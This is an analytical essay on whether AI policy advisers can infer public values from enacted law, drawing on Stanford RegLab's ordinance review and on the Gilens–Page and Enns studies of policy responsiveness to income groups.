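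Legislators who leave a law alone are plausibly endorsing it only if they know it exists. Stanford HAI's *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (2025) puts San Francisco's municipal code and the resolutions of its Board of Supervisors at 16 million words, which would take about six months to read at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week. A civil grand jury found that the city had no central list of its commissions. McAdams's argument assumes that legislators risk their seats over a law, so it doesn't apply to ordinances that voters have never heard of.

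For *Hidden in Plain Text*, Stanford RegLab, a research group that works with governments, collected about 9 million sections of local law from 9,623 jurisdictions, which cover roughly 75% of the US population. A language model picked out sections that mention any of eight protected categories of people, then narrowed these to sections that treat people in those categories differently. The researchers grouped the model's explanations by type and removed groups that were probably harmless, such as accommodations for disabled people. The model then classified and rated the rest so that human reviewers could start with the most likely problems.

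The tool flagged nearly 10,000 laws for review. The reviewers found ordinances from the early 1900s against "lewd women", licensing rules for "minstrel" shows, and bans on non-citizens running bowling alleys, taxi services and tattoo studios. The project's *Cluster Atlas* lists about 500 jurisdictions that exclude non-citizens from business licences. A flag doesn't establish that a law is invalid, and the project's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) tells users to have a qualified lawyer check each provision.

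These ordinances are a problem for anyone who wants a model to learn public values from law, and giving old laws less weight would only partly solve it. Nay suggests that recent legislation may be a more current guide to opinion, and he treats the choice of weights as an open research question. But a law against murder may be older than a law against minstrel shows, and legislators may have left it alone because everyone agrees with it. Dated wording can also be a clue, though a discriminatory rule in modern language wouldn't provide one. In an example from *Appendix for Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), a rule bars "lunatics" from testifying if they can't understand an oath, and the model marked it as not contemporary but not repealed.

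Some of the ordinances may not be out of date. If most residents of a town still want to keep non-citizens out of the taxi trade, the ordinance records their view accurately. The objection is then that a majority shouldn't be able to do this to a minority, which applies equally to an adviser that follows a survey. Supporters of enacted law can answer this objection better than supporters of polls, because the US Constitution is also law and overrides local ordinances. That answer settles clear cases but not disputed ones, such as zoning rules that restrict homes for people with disabilities, where lawyers disagree about what the Constitution requires.

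Nay argues that statutes are especially useful where polls are missing, which is often the case for local matters. But Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues point out in *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (2026) that machine-readable collections of legal text largely lack local ordinances, and they are releasing a collection to fill the gap. Local codes govern zoning and housing, among other subjects, so a model trained mainly on federal and state law would have the least information about the rules closest to the rent cap.

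Policies that nobody enacted are harder still to learn from. If a city has no rent cap, the reason may be that residents oppose one, that the council never discussed it, or that landlords blocked it. The city's code looks the same in all three cases. Nay says that the absence of a law is also informative, and it is, but usually much less so than a statute. Political systems tend to keep existing policies whatever the direction of the proposed change, a tendency known as status quo bias. If a legislature adopts 40 of 100 policies that most people want and 10 of 100 that most people oppose, 80% of the adopted policies are popular, so adoption is good evidence of support. Of the 150 policies it didn't adopt, 40% are popular, compared with 50% of all 200, so the lack of a law is only weak evidence of opposition.

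### When lobbyists shape the record

Nay concedes that interest groups influence legislation and that law partly reflects who has held power. Political scientists have tried to measure how much influence interest groups and high earners have. In the example above, suppose organised interests could block all but 15 of the 100 popular policies. The legislature would then adopt 25 policies, of which only 60% were popular, and 49% of the policies it didn't adopt would also be popular. Enacted law would be a poor guide to public opinion, and it would be almost impossible to infer from the absence of a law whether the public wanted one.

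In the rent-cap example, the adviser that follows likely outcomes and the one that follows enacted law both answered "no", and their reasons may be more closely related than they appear. If landlords persuaded the state to ban rent limits, the adviser that follows enacted law is also deferring to landlords, through influence they exerted some years earlier.

Nay's defence is that the public can take its objections to elected representatives. If landlords win a vote in a legislature, reporters can find out who voted with them and a later legislature can reverse the result. Someone who influences how a company trains a model may leave no public record and no way to undo that influence. This is a good argument for preferring law to a model's default stance, but it doesn't show that a law landlords secured reflects what tenants value.

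Language models could make the problem worse. In his lobbying test, Nay had GPT-3.5 write on behalf of the drug company Alkermes to the sponsor of a bill that would make Medicare negotiate drug prices. The first letter praised the bill and asked for changes that would do the company little good. Nay then told the model that the company wanted higher profits and less regulation, and told it to present the changes as serving broader purposes. The second letter still praised the bill, but asked that negotiators consider what companies spend on research, manufacturing and marketing.

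Nay sees a possible benefit in cheap letters, which might help charities and individuals more than large companies, although he thinks campaign donations matter more than letters. He worries that many small interventions by models could gradually move policy away from what citizens want. Later models that learned values from the law would then be learning partly from earlier models.

For this reason, Nay wants to reserve lawmaking for people, and he defines it broadly enough to include proposing legislation and issuing agency rules. An AI policy adviser that drafts a regulation comes close to lawmaking in this sense, and may already be doing it. Nay asks when a helpful tool becomes a key input to lawmaking, but leaves the question open. So although he argues for learning values from law, he might not want a ministry to use the resulting model for drafting.

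### Law as a limit and law as a goal

An adviser can treat law as a limit on its recommendations or as their goal. If law is a limit, the adviser takes its purpose from elsewhere, such as a survey or the minister, and looks for the option that best serves it among those the official has the power to adopt. If law is the goal, the adviser also takes its purpose from law, by inferring from existing statutes what the public values, and recommends whatever serves those values best.

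Treating law as a limit is much easier to defend, since a council that adopts an unlawful rent cap will probably lose in court. But how much this narrows the options depends on who is asking. The state's ban binds the city council, but the state legislature could repeal it. A national parliament may have few legal limits apart from a constitution and some treaties. So an adviser that treats law only as a limit gives powerful officials the least guidance.

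An adviser may still mention options that officials cannot lawfully adopt, because one that discussed only lawful options would be useless to anyone who wanted to reform the law.

Nay himself is cautious about the more ambitious claim that law can supply an AI system's goal. He observes that public law consists mostly of prohibitions, and he thinks it is unclear how far it can guide a system in choosing which improvements to pursue. He expects public law to work mainly as constraints on a system's actions, while the instructions of the people the system serves shape its objectives.

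Officials ask drafters for new rules when they want something that existing law doesn't provide. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) separates using AI to research the law from using it to change the law. A model can be excellent at the research and still have no basis for deciding what to change. In San Francisco, for example, a measure required the city to simplify its system of advisory bodies. STARA, a tool the Stanford researchers built to find and compile legal provisions, could help list those bodies. But the decision to have fewer of them came from the measure, and a complete list wouldn't show which ones to abolish.

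An adviser that took current law as a full statement of what the public wants would have to oppose every amendment, including popular ones. As a partial solution, Nay suggests that a model could study how legislators have changed an area of law over time and infer what they were trying to achieve. Suppose a state has raised the notice that landlords must give before a rent increase from 30 days to 60 and then to 90. A model might conclude that legislators want to protect tenants and propose 120 days. But the legislators may have stopped at 90 because they thought it was enough, and the sequence of amendments fits both explanations.

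### Reasoning from the principles behind the law

Judges also have to decide questions that existing law doesn't settle. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares judges with AI models. A judge extends patterns in earlier decisions to a new case, much as a model extends patterns in its training data to a new request. These patterns often support several answers. A judge then chooses among them by considering justice or good policy, and developers try to give models principles, such as fairness, for making similar choices.

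Caputo draws on two legal theorists whose disagreement matters for policy advice. Ronald Dworkin held that a judge should look for the principles that both fit past decisions and justify them best. This approach gives supporters of enacted law a reply to the charge that law can't guide its own reform. For example, a ban on non-citizens running bowling alleys fits badly with the US Constitution's principle of equal protection. An adviser that reasoned from principles could treat the ban as a mistake and recommend repeal without consulting a poll.

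The method works less well on the rent cap. American law protects owners' control of their property, which fits a ban on caps, but it also protects tenants against some kinds of unfair treatment, which fits a cap. The adviser has to decide which principle matters more here, and Caputo asks whose values should count when existing rules leave room for choice. Dworkin was also describing judges, who are supposed to be bound by earlier decisions, whereas voters elect legislators partly so that they can depart from what earlier legislators did.

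Cass Sunstein describes legal reasoning as drawing analogies between cases. He points out that people can agree on a result while disagreeing about the reasons for it. Legislation often passes this way. Suppose a council creates a register of landlords because some members want safer housing and others want to catch tax evaders. A model that tried to extend "the purpose" of the register to a new question would have at least two purposes to choose from, and the text might give no reason to prefer either.

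Caputo concludes that AI and law should both help people act and achieve their own goals. One way to apply this to lawmaking would be to let AI agents speak for people while a legislature considers a bill, much as each agent in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* presents a named person's views. A tenant who would never read a 200-page housing bill could have an agent read it and object to the clause that affects her. This would record what people want on questions that no statute addresses, where enacted law is least informative.

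It would also change the target, because an adviser that relied on the agents' submissions would follow stated preferences and treat the law as a limit. Nay's concern about lobbying would apply as well, because a legislator who received 10,000 submissions from agents would need a way to check that they represented 10,000 people.

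## Statistical studies of whose preferences become policy

Nay's case for enacted law depends on legislators following public opinion at least roughly. Political scientists have tested this by collecting policies that pollsters asked Americans about and checking which ones the government adopted. In the best-known studies, the opinions of high earners predicted adoption and everyone else's hardly mattered. A reanalysis published in May 2026 shows that the data can't support a conclusion that strong, but it doesn't show that everyone's opinion counts equally.

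### How Gilens measured responsiveness

Martin Gilens, a political scientist, assembled the main dataset for an article in 2005 and a book, *Affluence and Influence*, in 2012. He and his assistants collected national survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy. They dropped constitutional amendments, matters for the Supreme Court and changes that the government made only in part, which left 1,779 proposals. For each one, Gilens estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, and he calls those at the 90th affluent. His team searched news reports, government data and academic papers to find whether the change happened within four years of the survey.

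The analysis uses an equation of the same form as the one for legislators' votes:

Policy = α + β Preferences + e

*Policy* is 1 if the government made the change and 0 if it didn't, and *Preferences* is a group's support for the change. As before, the slope β is responsiveness. The intercept α is the part of the chance of adoption that doesn't vary with support. Because a chance must be between 0 and 1, Gilens fitted a curve instead of a straight line and measured support *p* by its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

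*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) reproduced Gilens's results from his public data. Across all the proposals, β was 0.31 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, so policy seemed to respond to both. Gilens thought that this understated the difference in influence, because the groups mostly want the same things. Support among the affluent has a correlation of 0.94 with support at the median and 0.84 with support among the poor, so policy would appear to respond to the poor even if officials listened only to the affluent.

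Gilens dealt with this by keeping only the proposals on which support differed by more than 10 percentage points between the two groups he was comparing. For the poor and the affluent, 723 proposals remained, and β was now 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor. On the fitted curves, a rise in support from 20% to 80% among the affluent increases the chance of adoption from 20% to 47%, while the same rise among the poor increases it from 34% to 35%. When he compared the median group with the affluent on 322 proposals, the median group did no better than the poor had. He concluded that when the groups disagree, policy responds to the preferences of the affluent but not to those of the other groups.

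### Adding interest groups

In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) instead used all 1,779 proposals and put three possible influences into one equation: support among people at the median income, support among the affluent, and the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and industries.

To measure the last of these, they gave one point to each group strongly in favour of a proposal and half a point to each group somewhat in favour, for a total of *F*. They scored the groups against it in the same way, for a total of *O*. The score is ln(*F* + 1) − ln(*O* + 1). The logarithm makes each additional group on a side count for less. The first strong supporter adds 0.69 to the score, and the eleventh adds 0.09.

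| Influence | Coefficient on its own | Coefficient with all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Support at the median income | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Support among the affluent | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest-group positions | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The preferences of people at the median income, the preferences of affluent people and the positions of interest groups each predict adoption on their own. When all three are in the same equation, the coefficient for the median group falls almost to zero. With the other two influences held at neutral, the government adopts about 30% of proposals whether few or many people at the median support them. It adopts 18% of proposals that one in five affluent people support and 45% of those that four in five support. The adoption rate rises from 16% when five interest groups are strongly opposed to 47% when groups are strongly in favour.

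Interest groups' positions had almost no correlation with the opinions of median-income citizens (0.04). When Gilens and Page separated business groups from mass-membership groups such as unions, business groups as a whole had nearly twice the effect, mostly because about twice as many of them took part in each issue. Individual groups of either kind had about the same influence.

People in the middle still often get the policies they want, because the affluent want them too. Together, the three influences explain only 7.4% of the variation in whether proposals become policy.

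### Most proposals fail

Policy outcomes also reflect a bias toward the status quo. When a narrow majority of the public wanted a change, the government made it about 30% of the time. When 80% wanted it, the rate rose only to 43%. Even when both the affluent and the interest groups strongly supported a change, the rate was just 56%. The changes that failed despite that support included tax cuts as well as extra money for schools and colleges, so the bias isn't simply a preference for smaller government.

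Gilens and Page attribute much of the bias toward the status quo to the design of American government, in which either chamber of Congress, the president, the states and the rules of Congress can each stop a proposal. Interest groups add to this bias. They took sides on 1,357 of the proposals, and most of the groups involved opposed the change in 55% of those cases and favoured it in 36%.

### How leaving out agreement can mislead

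Studying only proposals with a preference gap, as Gilens did, can go wrong, though it seems sensible because cases where everyone agrees can't show whom officials listen to. A reader's comment on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?* (2026) illustrates the problem with four hypothetical policies. Each policy's chance of adoption equals either the average of poor and rich support or rich support alone.

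| Policy | Poor in favour | Rich in favour | Chance if both count equally | Chance if only the rich count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 70% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Fitting a straight line for one group at a time gives these values of β:

| True situation | Group | All four policies | Middle two only |
|---|---|---|---|
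| Both count equally | Poor | 0.69 | 0 |
| Both count equally | Rich | 0.69 | 0 |
| Only the rich count | Poor | 0.38 | −1 |
| Only the rich count | Rich | 1 | 1 |

The column for all four policies shows the problem Gilens was trying to solve. When only the rich count, the poor still have a β of 0.38 because they agree with the rich on policies 1 and 4. But using only the middle two policies gives equally wrong answers. When both groups count equally, each appears to have no influence, because any gain in support from one comes with an equal loss from the other.

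This example makes both groups look powerless, whereas Gilens found that only the poor were. Enns's explanation needs one more fact about the data. Proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did were also more likely to pass at any given level of support. An invented example with four more policies, all with preference gaps, shows the effect:

| Policy | Poor in favour | Rich in favour | Chance of adoption |
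|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| D | 60% | 40% | 40% |

The rich support policies A and B more than the poor do, while the poor are more supportive of C and D. From A to B, support among the poor rises by 20 points, and so does the chance of adoption. The same happens from C to D, so β for the poor is 1 within each pair. Across all four policies it is 0, because A and D have the same chance of adoption even though three times as many poor people support D as support A. For the rich, β is 1 both within each pair and across all four policies.

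Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. Requiring a preference gap makes it worse by pushing the two sets of proposals apart. If support among the affluent must be more than 10 points higher than among the poor, support among the poor can't reach 90%. If support among the poor must be more than 10 points higher than among the affluent, it must be above 10%.

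Enns checked in three ways whether this was happening in the real data. First, he generated 1,000 artificial datasets in which the poor and the affluent had exactly equal influence, and applied Gilens's method to them. The method typically gave a β of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as Gilens's 0.02 and 0.46. Next, he discarded proposals until support was spread in the same way in both sets, and β rose to 0.44 for the poor, against 0.31 for the affluent. Finally, he kept all 723 proposals but gave each set its own intercept, and β was 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

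The evidence is weaker for people in the middle. Balancing the two sets raised the coefficient (β) for this group from about zero to 0.66, but left only 166 proposals. With separate intercepts, the coefficient was 0.25, which is small enough to be due to chance.

The same method has produced odd results about other groups. Two studies that used it found that US policy ignored women's preferences or even went against them. That would be strange behavior for politicians, since women are more than half of the population and vote more than men do. Enns found that the method also makes Democrats and independents look powerless. Once the two sets had separate intercepts, β was positive for all three groups.

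### What the correction leaves open

In the table of policies A to D, the chance of adoption equals support among the rich in every row. Two different governments would produce exactly these numbers, so the table can't be used to distinguish them. One follows only the rich. The other gives the rich and the poor equal weight, then adds 10 points to the chance of adopting any policy the rich like more and subtracts 10 points from the chance of adopting any policy the poor like more.

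Enns found the same difficulty in realistic data. When he built artificial datasets in which only the affluent had any influence, the corrected method still estimated a β of 0.31 for the poor. He concludes that Gilens's data can't show whether policy responds to the preferences of the poor.

Gelman asked him whether the political conclusion had changed much, since proposals are still more likely to be adopted when the affluent support them more than the poor do. By Enns's estimates, if two proposals had equal support among the affluent, the one with less support among the poor than among the affluent had about twice the odds of adoption of the one with more. For example, 81% of the affluent supported ending a tax penalty on married couples, and the same share supported helping poorer students pay for college. Among the poor, 52% supported the first and 94% supported the second, and proposals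 like the first were more likely to pass.

Enns answered that this is a different mechanism from responsiveness, because officials don't know how much more support a policy has in one income group than in another and would have little reason to act on the difference if they did. He also doubted that it benefits the affluent. In 1986, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor wanted to cut $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. The pattern made such a cut more likely to pass, although 83% of the affluent didn't want it.

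His second answer is only partly convincing, because it shows that affluent people can also lose but doesn't make the pattern any better for the poor. His first answer leaves open what does cause the pattern. The political scientist Robert Erikson suggests that proposals popular with the poor face a harder political environment, which could include organised interests and the very rich. Terry Bouricius, a political theorist commenting on the article's journal page, points out that nearly all members of Congress are in the top 10% of earners and may share that group's views. Gelman's own research on American states found that differences between Republican and Democratic states followed the opinions of richer voters more closely than those of poorer ones. He suggests that politicians' positions could therefore match richer voters' views without politicians listening to them in particular.

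Simpson's paradox doesn't directly affect the 2014 article, because Gilens and Page used all 1,779 proposals. (The polling newsletter Strength In Numbers conflates the two analyses in its summary.) Enns has a separate objection to the article. Without adjustment, its equation gives the middle a coefficient of −0.93 and the affluent 1.66, which would mean that support from the middle makes a proposal less likely to become policy. Gilens and Page considered these figures implausible and attributed them to survey errors that affect both groups at once. They estimated the size of those errors and removed them, which produced the published coefficients of 0.03 and 0.76. Enns shows that the results change greatly with the size of this adjustment, and argues that their estimate of the errors is almost certainly too high.

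He suggests studying the public as a whole instead. When he put general public support into an equation with interest-group positions, the coefficients were 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups, with every influence measured on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that business groups don't simply overrule the public. It is weaker evidence about the role of income, because support among the general public has a correlation of 0.95 with support among the affluent, so a government that followed only the affluent would also seem to follow the public.

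Gilens had already answered a related argument by Enns, who proposed in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that people in the middle don't revolt because policy usually matches what they want. In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (2015), Gilens objected that getting your way only when richer people agree with you is no substitute for having influence. He added that the affluent were twice as likely to get policies they strongly favoured. Enns responded that this figure came from about 5% of the proposals, and that equal treatment would have changed only about 20 outcomes in more than two decades. Gilens also gave Enns comments on the 2026 article before it appeared, but neither he nor Page is among those who responded on the journal's page.

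For an AI policy adviser, this older dispute matters as much as the statistical one. Whether public opinion influenced past policy or merely coincided with it makes no difference to an official who only wants to know what will pass, but it does matter to one who wants to know whether past policy carries the public's authority.

### The affluent and the very rich

An income at the 90th percentile doesn't buy much access to politicians. Enns puts that income at about $155,000 for a household in 2022, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. The political networks of the very rich can require annual donations larger than that.

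Gilens and Page used their affluent group as a stand-in for an elite, though they knew it wasn't one in the usual sense. They cited a 2011 survey with 13 policy questions, in which the views of the top 2% of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10% but at only 0.69 with those of the average respondent. They reasoned that if the affluent are an imperfect measure of the rich, the rich must have even more influence than they had estimated. However, the top 2% make up a fifth of the top 10%, which raises the first correlation a little.

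Enns used a survey of wealthy people in the Chicago area, half of whom had at least $7.5 million. Across 66 policy questions, their views had a correlation of 0.67 with those of the general public, who are a close match for the median group. The affluent have a correlation of 0.94 with the median group. These two numbers limit how similar the affluent and the very rich can be. Their correlation can't exceed

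0.94 × 0.67 + √((1 − 0.94²)(1 − 0.67²)) ≈ 0.88

So the affluent must be closer to the median than to the very rich. This calculation assumes that both correlations would hold for a single set of questions, but they come from different surveys in different decades. Still, it is a good reason not to treat Gilens's results as measurements of billionaires' influence, which may be great but can't be detected with this dataset.

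### Who wins when groups take opposite sides

Omar Bashir (2015) was also concerned about how closely the groups' opinions matched. *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (Elkjær and Klitgaard 2021), a review of the field, covers his critique and Gilens's reply. Bashir generated artificial data in which the middle had substantial influence, with a coefficient of 0.41, and reported that the 2014 method put it near zero in more than 20% of trials. Gilens (2016) found two mistakes. The simulation reduced the 0.41 before the test began, then kept only the roughly 5% of artificial datasets that resembled the real results. Without these steps, the method gave a near-zero estimate less than 1% of the time. Gilens's reply answers the simulation but not Enns's objection to the adjustment for survey errors.

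Bashir also found 185 proposals on which the middle and the affluent took opposite sides, and the middle got its way on 47% of them. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) also counted wins in Gilens's data and found 47% for the middle and 53% for the affluent.

Status quo bias makes this apparent near-equality hard to interpret. Suppose officials ignore both groups and adopt 30% of proposals at random. If the middle opposes the change in 60 disputes out of 100 and favours it in 40, it will win 42 of the first kind and 12 of the second, or 54 in total, without having any influence. In the real disputes, the middle opposed change more often than the affluent did. Its 47% win rate therefore contradicts some press reports that it loses nearly every time, but doesn't show that officials listened to it.

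Many of the cases also overlap. At least nine of the survey questions were about the North American Free Trade Agreement, and each counts as a separate win for the affluent, although Congress approved the agreement only once.

Studies of real votes avoid some of the problems with surveys. Brunner, Ross and Washington (2013) compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how residents of the state's poorest and richest neighbourhoods voted on the same proposals. They didn't find that poorer residents were less well represented.

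### Results from other studies and countries

Elkjær and Klitgaard gathered 1,163 estimates of policy responsiveness from 25 studies. In about two thirds of the comparisons between rich and poor, policy followed the rich more closely, and in 12% it followed the poor more closely. The two were roughly equal in 5%, and the rest were unclear. In 32% of comparisons, policy seemed to move towards what the rich wanted and away from what the poor wanted, which is puzzling because the two groups usually agree.

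Most of these extreme results come from studies that put several groups into one equation, as Gilens and Page did. The probability of an extreme result was 59% with this method, compared with 8% when a study estimated responsiveness to each group separately.

The combined equation may reveal real differences in power that the separate ones hide, or it may exaggerate small errors in the data. If poor and rich people want exactly the same policies but the poor answer surveys less consistently, the equation will attribute most of the influence to the rich, because their answers are a more accurate measure of what everyone wants. Gilens replied that errors in his data were about the same size at every income level. Elkjær and Klitgaard nevertheless lean towards the error explanation. They expected real differences in power to be smaller in Europe, where unions are stronger and private money matters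 less in campaigns, but the choice of method had an equally strong effect there.

The bias towards the rich looked stronger outside the United States. About 7 in 10 comparisons of rich and poor in other countries gave the extreme result, compared with 3 in 10 in the US. Researchers who applied Gilens's approach to Germany and the Netherlands nearly reproduced his results, and a study of Swiss referendums found that only the rich had independent influence. Germany and Denmark have more equal incomes and higher turnout than the United States, so it would be odd if they really were less equal politically. The difference may be partly because researchers outside the US rely more on combined equations.

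Timing may be another part of the explanation. Elkjær and Iversen (2020) found that year-to-year changes in social spending in 21 democracies followed the preferences of the rich, but that the long-run level of spending followed those of the middle class. In Denmark, Elkjær (2020) found a pattern like the American one and attributed it to affluent Danes knowing more about the economy, which brought their wishes closer to standard economic policy. On this account, a government could appear to obey the rich when both were responding to the same economic news.

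Some later European studies use the preference gap itself as the predictor, and Enns criticises this too. If *R* is support among the rich and *P* is support among the poor, the equation is

Policy = α + β(*R* − *P*) + e = α + β*R* − β*P* + e

The two groups must then have equal and opposite effects. If β is positive, each additional poor supporter makes government action less likely in the equation, whatever the data would show if *R* and *P* had separate coefficients.

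The party in power makes some difference, at least in the US. Studies found that Republicans represented the rich better than the poor in about 8 out of 10 comparisons, and Democrats in about 2 out of 3. Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019) suggest that this difference between the parties arises because senators respond to voters of their own party, and Republican voters are richer on average. Party made almost no difference to how well middle-income people were represented compared with the rich. Elkjær and Klitgaard wrote in 2021 that researchers had hardly studied whether left-wing governments outside the US treat income groups more equally than right-wing ones. A model trained on one country's records could therefore wrongly treat the habits of a long-governing party as a permanent feature of that country's politics.

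### What a model would learn from records of adoption

A model trained to forecast policy from records like these would first learn to predict no change, whichever account of influence is correct. The government adopted 588 of the 1,779 proposals, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 67% of the time. Even on proposals with 80% public support, "no" would be right more often than "yes".

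An official who treats such a forecast as advice will get cautious advice, though not necessarily advice that favours landlords. The official could check for such a tilt by asking the model about a policy and its reverse. If the model gives a new rent cap a 25% chance of passing in a city without one, and repeal a 25% chance in a similar city that has one, it has learned status quo bias. If it gives the cap 15% and repeal 40%, it has also learned that caps have powerful opponents.

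The model would learn different things about influence depending on how it explained past policy decisions. In the rent-cap example, 70% of poorer households and 30% of the richest fifth supported the cap. If those groups were comparable to Gilens's poor and affluent, and the city to the federal government, his curve for the affluent would give the cap a 24% chance of adoption, and Enns's corrected curve for the poor would give it 25%.

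The two forecasts are almost identical, but they lead to different advice about what to do next. Suppose tenants' groups could raise support among poorer households from 70% to 90%. On Gilens's account, the effort would be wasted because the chance would stay at 24%. On the corrected curve, the chance would rise to 34%. If Enns is right that the data can't separate the influence of different income groups, an honest answer from a model would be that it is unclear which would happen.

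A developer could build an accurate policy forecaster that gives nearly all the weight to either middle-income or affluent people, so a high accuracy score wouldn't show which weighting is right. Bashir swapped the two groups' coefficients in the 2014 equation, giving the middle 0.76 and the affluent 0.03, and it still predicted almost the same number of policy changes. The choice of weights would affect predictions only on proposals where the groups disagree, and a forecaster would have few of these to learn from. In Gilens's data, the groups took opposite sides on about one in ten proposals.

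A model trained on bills instead of survey questions would have even less information, because legislative records omit ideas that pollsters asked about but Congress never took up.

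## Surveys and field experiments on what officials think the public wants

When a government adopts an unpopular policy, the officials responsible may have ignored the public, or they may have believed they were following it. Records of which policies passed don't show which. An AI policy adviser that reports public opinion can help only if an official is wrong about what people want and would act differently on learning the truth. Political scientists have asked officials to guess poll results to measure how often they are wrong, and have given legislators real polls to test whether they then act differently.

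### What American candidates believe about their districts

In *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2017) surveyed major-party candidates for US state legislatures in 2014, many of whom already held seats. About 1,800 replied, roughly a fifth of those invited. Each guessed what percentage of people in their district would agree with each of several policies. They compared these guesses with a survey of 56,200 Americans that used almost the same wording.

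| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Abortion always legal | 55% | 46% |
| Legal status for some illegal immigrants with jobs | 46% | 37% |
| Religious exemptions from covering birth control | 44% | 47% |
| Police may question suspected illegal immigrants | 38% | 50% |

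Politicians overestimated how conservative their constituents were on all seven policies, by 4 to 36 percentage points. A pilot survey of 1,606 candidates in 2012 found errors in the same direction on three policies. For example, about 9% of people wanted to abolish all federal welfare programmes, but the candidates guessed 32% on average.

People who are unsure of a percentage may guess near 50%, which would lead them to underestimate support for popular policies. This could explain much of the error on background checks. But it doesn't explain why the average guess for an assault rifle ban was well below 50%, or why politicians guessed 37% for legal status when the true figure was already below half.

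Politicians in districts with more support for a policy did guess higher numbers, so they had some knowledge of local opinion. In the terms used for policy, their perceptions were responsive to opinion but often not congruent with it. Republicans made the larger errors. In districts evenly split on same-sex marriage, the average Republican thought residents opposed it by nearly three to one. Democrats overestimated conservatism on six of the seven policies, usually by much less. In the few districts where both candidates replied, the Republicans still saw a more conservative public than the Democrats did, so they can't both have been right.

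Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians mistake the people they hear from for the public. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their US House member. The difference was about 9% where the member was a Democrat and 41% where the member was a Republican. Members of the National Rifle Association were nearly four times as likely as the general public to contact elected officials, which is consistent with the very large error on background checks. But these figures mostly concern members of Congress, so they are only indirect evidence about state candidates.

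Most of the candidates had taken no polls, and those who had taken more polls were not significantly more accurate. This suggests that data alone may not correct the error, though campaign polls may focus on who is winning rather than on what people think about policy.

### Congressional staff and the groups they listen to

Members of Congress depend on staff to tell them what their constituents think. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports an August 2016 survey of 101 senior staff from 91 offices, with a response rate of 9.6%. More than 80% called constituents' opinions or communications extremely or very important to their advice. Yet 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions.

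Staff who had worked in Congress longer were no more accurate, and electoral pressure did not seem to help much either. Among Republican staff who expected their member to win by only two points, the estimated error on background checks was still about 43 points.

Staff members' own opinions were a better predictor of their errors. Every Democrat underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, and nearly every Republican overestimated it. Across the survey's five issues, the guesses of staff who favoured a policy differed from those of staff who opposed it by 17 to 36 points. Psychologists call the assumption that other people share one's views the false consensus effect. In a Niskanen Center interview, the political scientists Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira described a large and persistent effect of this kind among unelected policy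 professionals, but they found less evidence of a general conservative bias. When researchers in a separate experiment encouraged officials not to project their own views onto the public, the officials overstated support for their preferred policies less but were no better at identifying the majority's position.

Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions, environmental groups and gun control groups also made larger errors. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues could not separate the effects of business and conservatism, because nearly all the business groups in their survey took conservative positions. The public was also more liberal than most staff thought on four of the five issues, so talking to any liberal group might have moved their guesses in the right direction, even if the group knew nothing about public opinion. Staff also choose whom to listen to, and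 may choose groups that already agree with them.

Two experiments within the survey tested the influence of outside groups more directly. In one, staff imagined receiving letters about a bill. Of those told that the writers worked for a large local company, 62% thought the letters were very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions. The figure was 34% for letters from ordinary constituents and 29% for letters from members of a non-profit citizens' group. Only 17 to 36 people saw each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but there's no obvious reason a company's employees should represent a district better than its other residents.

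The other experiment asked about campaign donors without requiring any staff member to admit that donors had influenced them. Half the staff saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a union representative, and reported how many had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had donated to their member's campaign. The first half averaged 2.84 and the second 3.30, which implies that about 45% of staff had gained a new perspective from a donor. With so few respondents, the 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to 98%. Gaining a new perspective from a donor also doesn't show that the donation changed anyone's mind.

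In follow-up interviews, staff said that their offices generally log every call, letter and email in a database, and that the tallies often inform recommendations on how to vote. In *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues describe congressional offices that also contact stakeholders to ask what they think. An AI policy adviser that summarised such a database perfectly would still give extra weight to people who write often and to people the office chose to ask. It would need a representative survey to correct an official's picture of the whole district.

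### Politicians in Europe and Canada

For *Inaccurate Politicians*, Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues interviewed 866 national and regional politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland in 2018 and 2019. Response rates ranged from 15% in Germany to 77% in Flanders. The researchers asked all of them to estimate the views of their own party's voters. The Swiss politicians also estimated opinion in their districts, while 488 politicians in the other countries estimated support among the general public, usually for eight policies.

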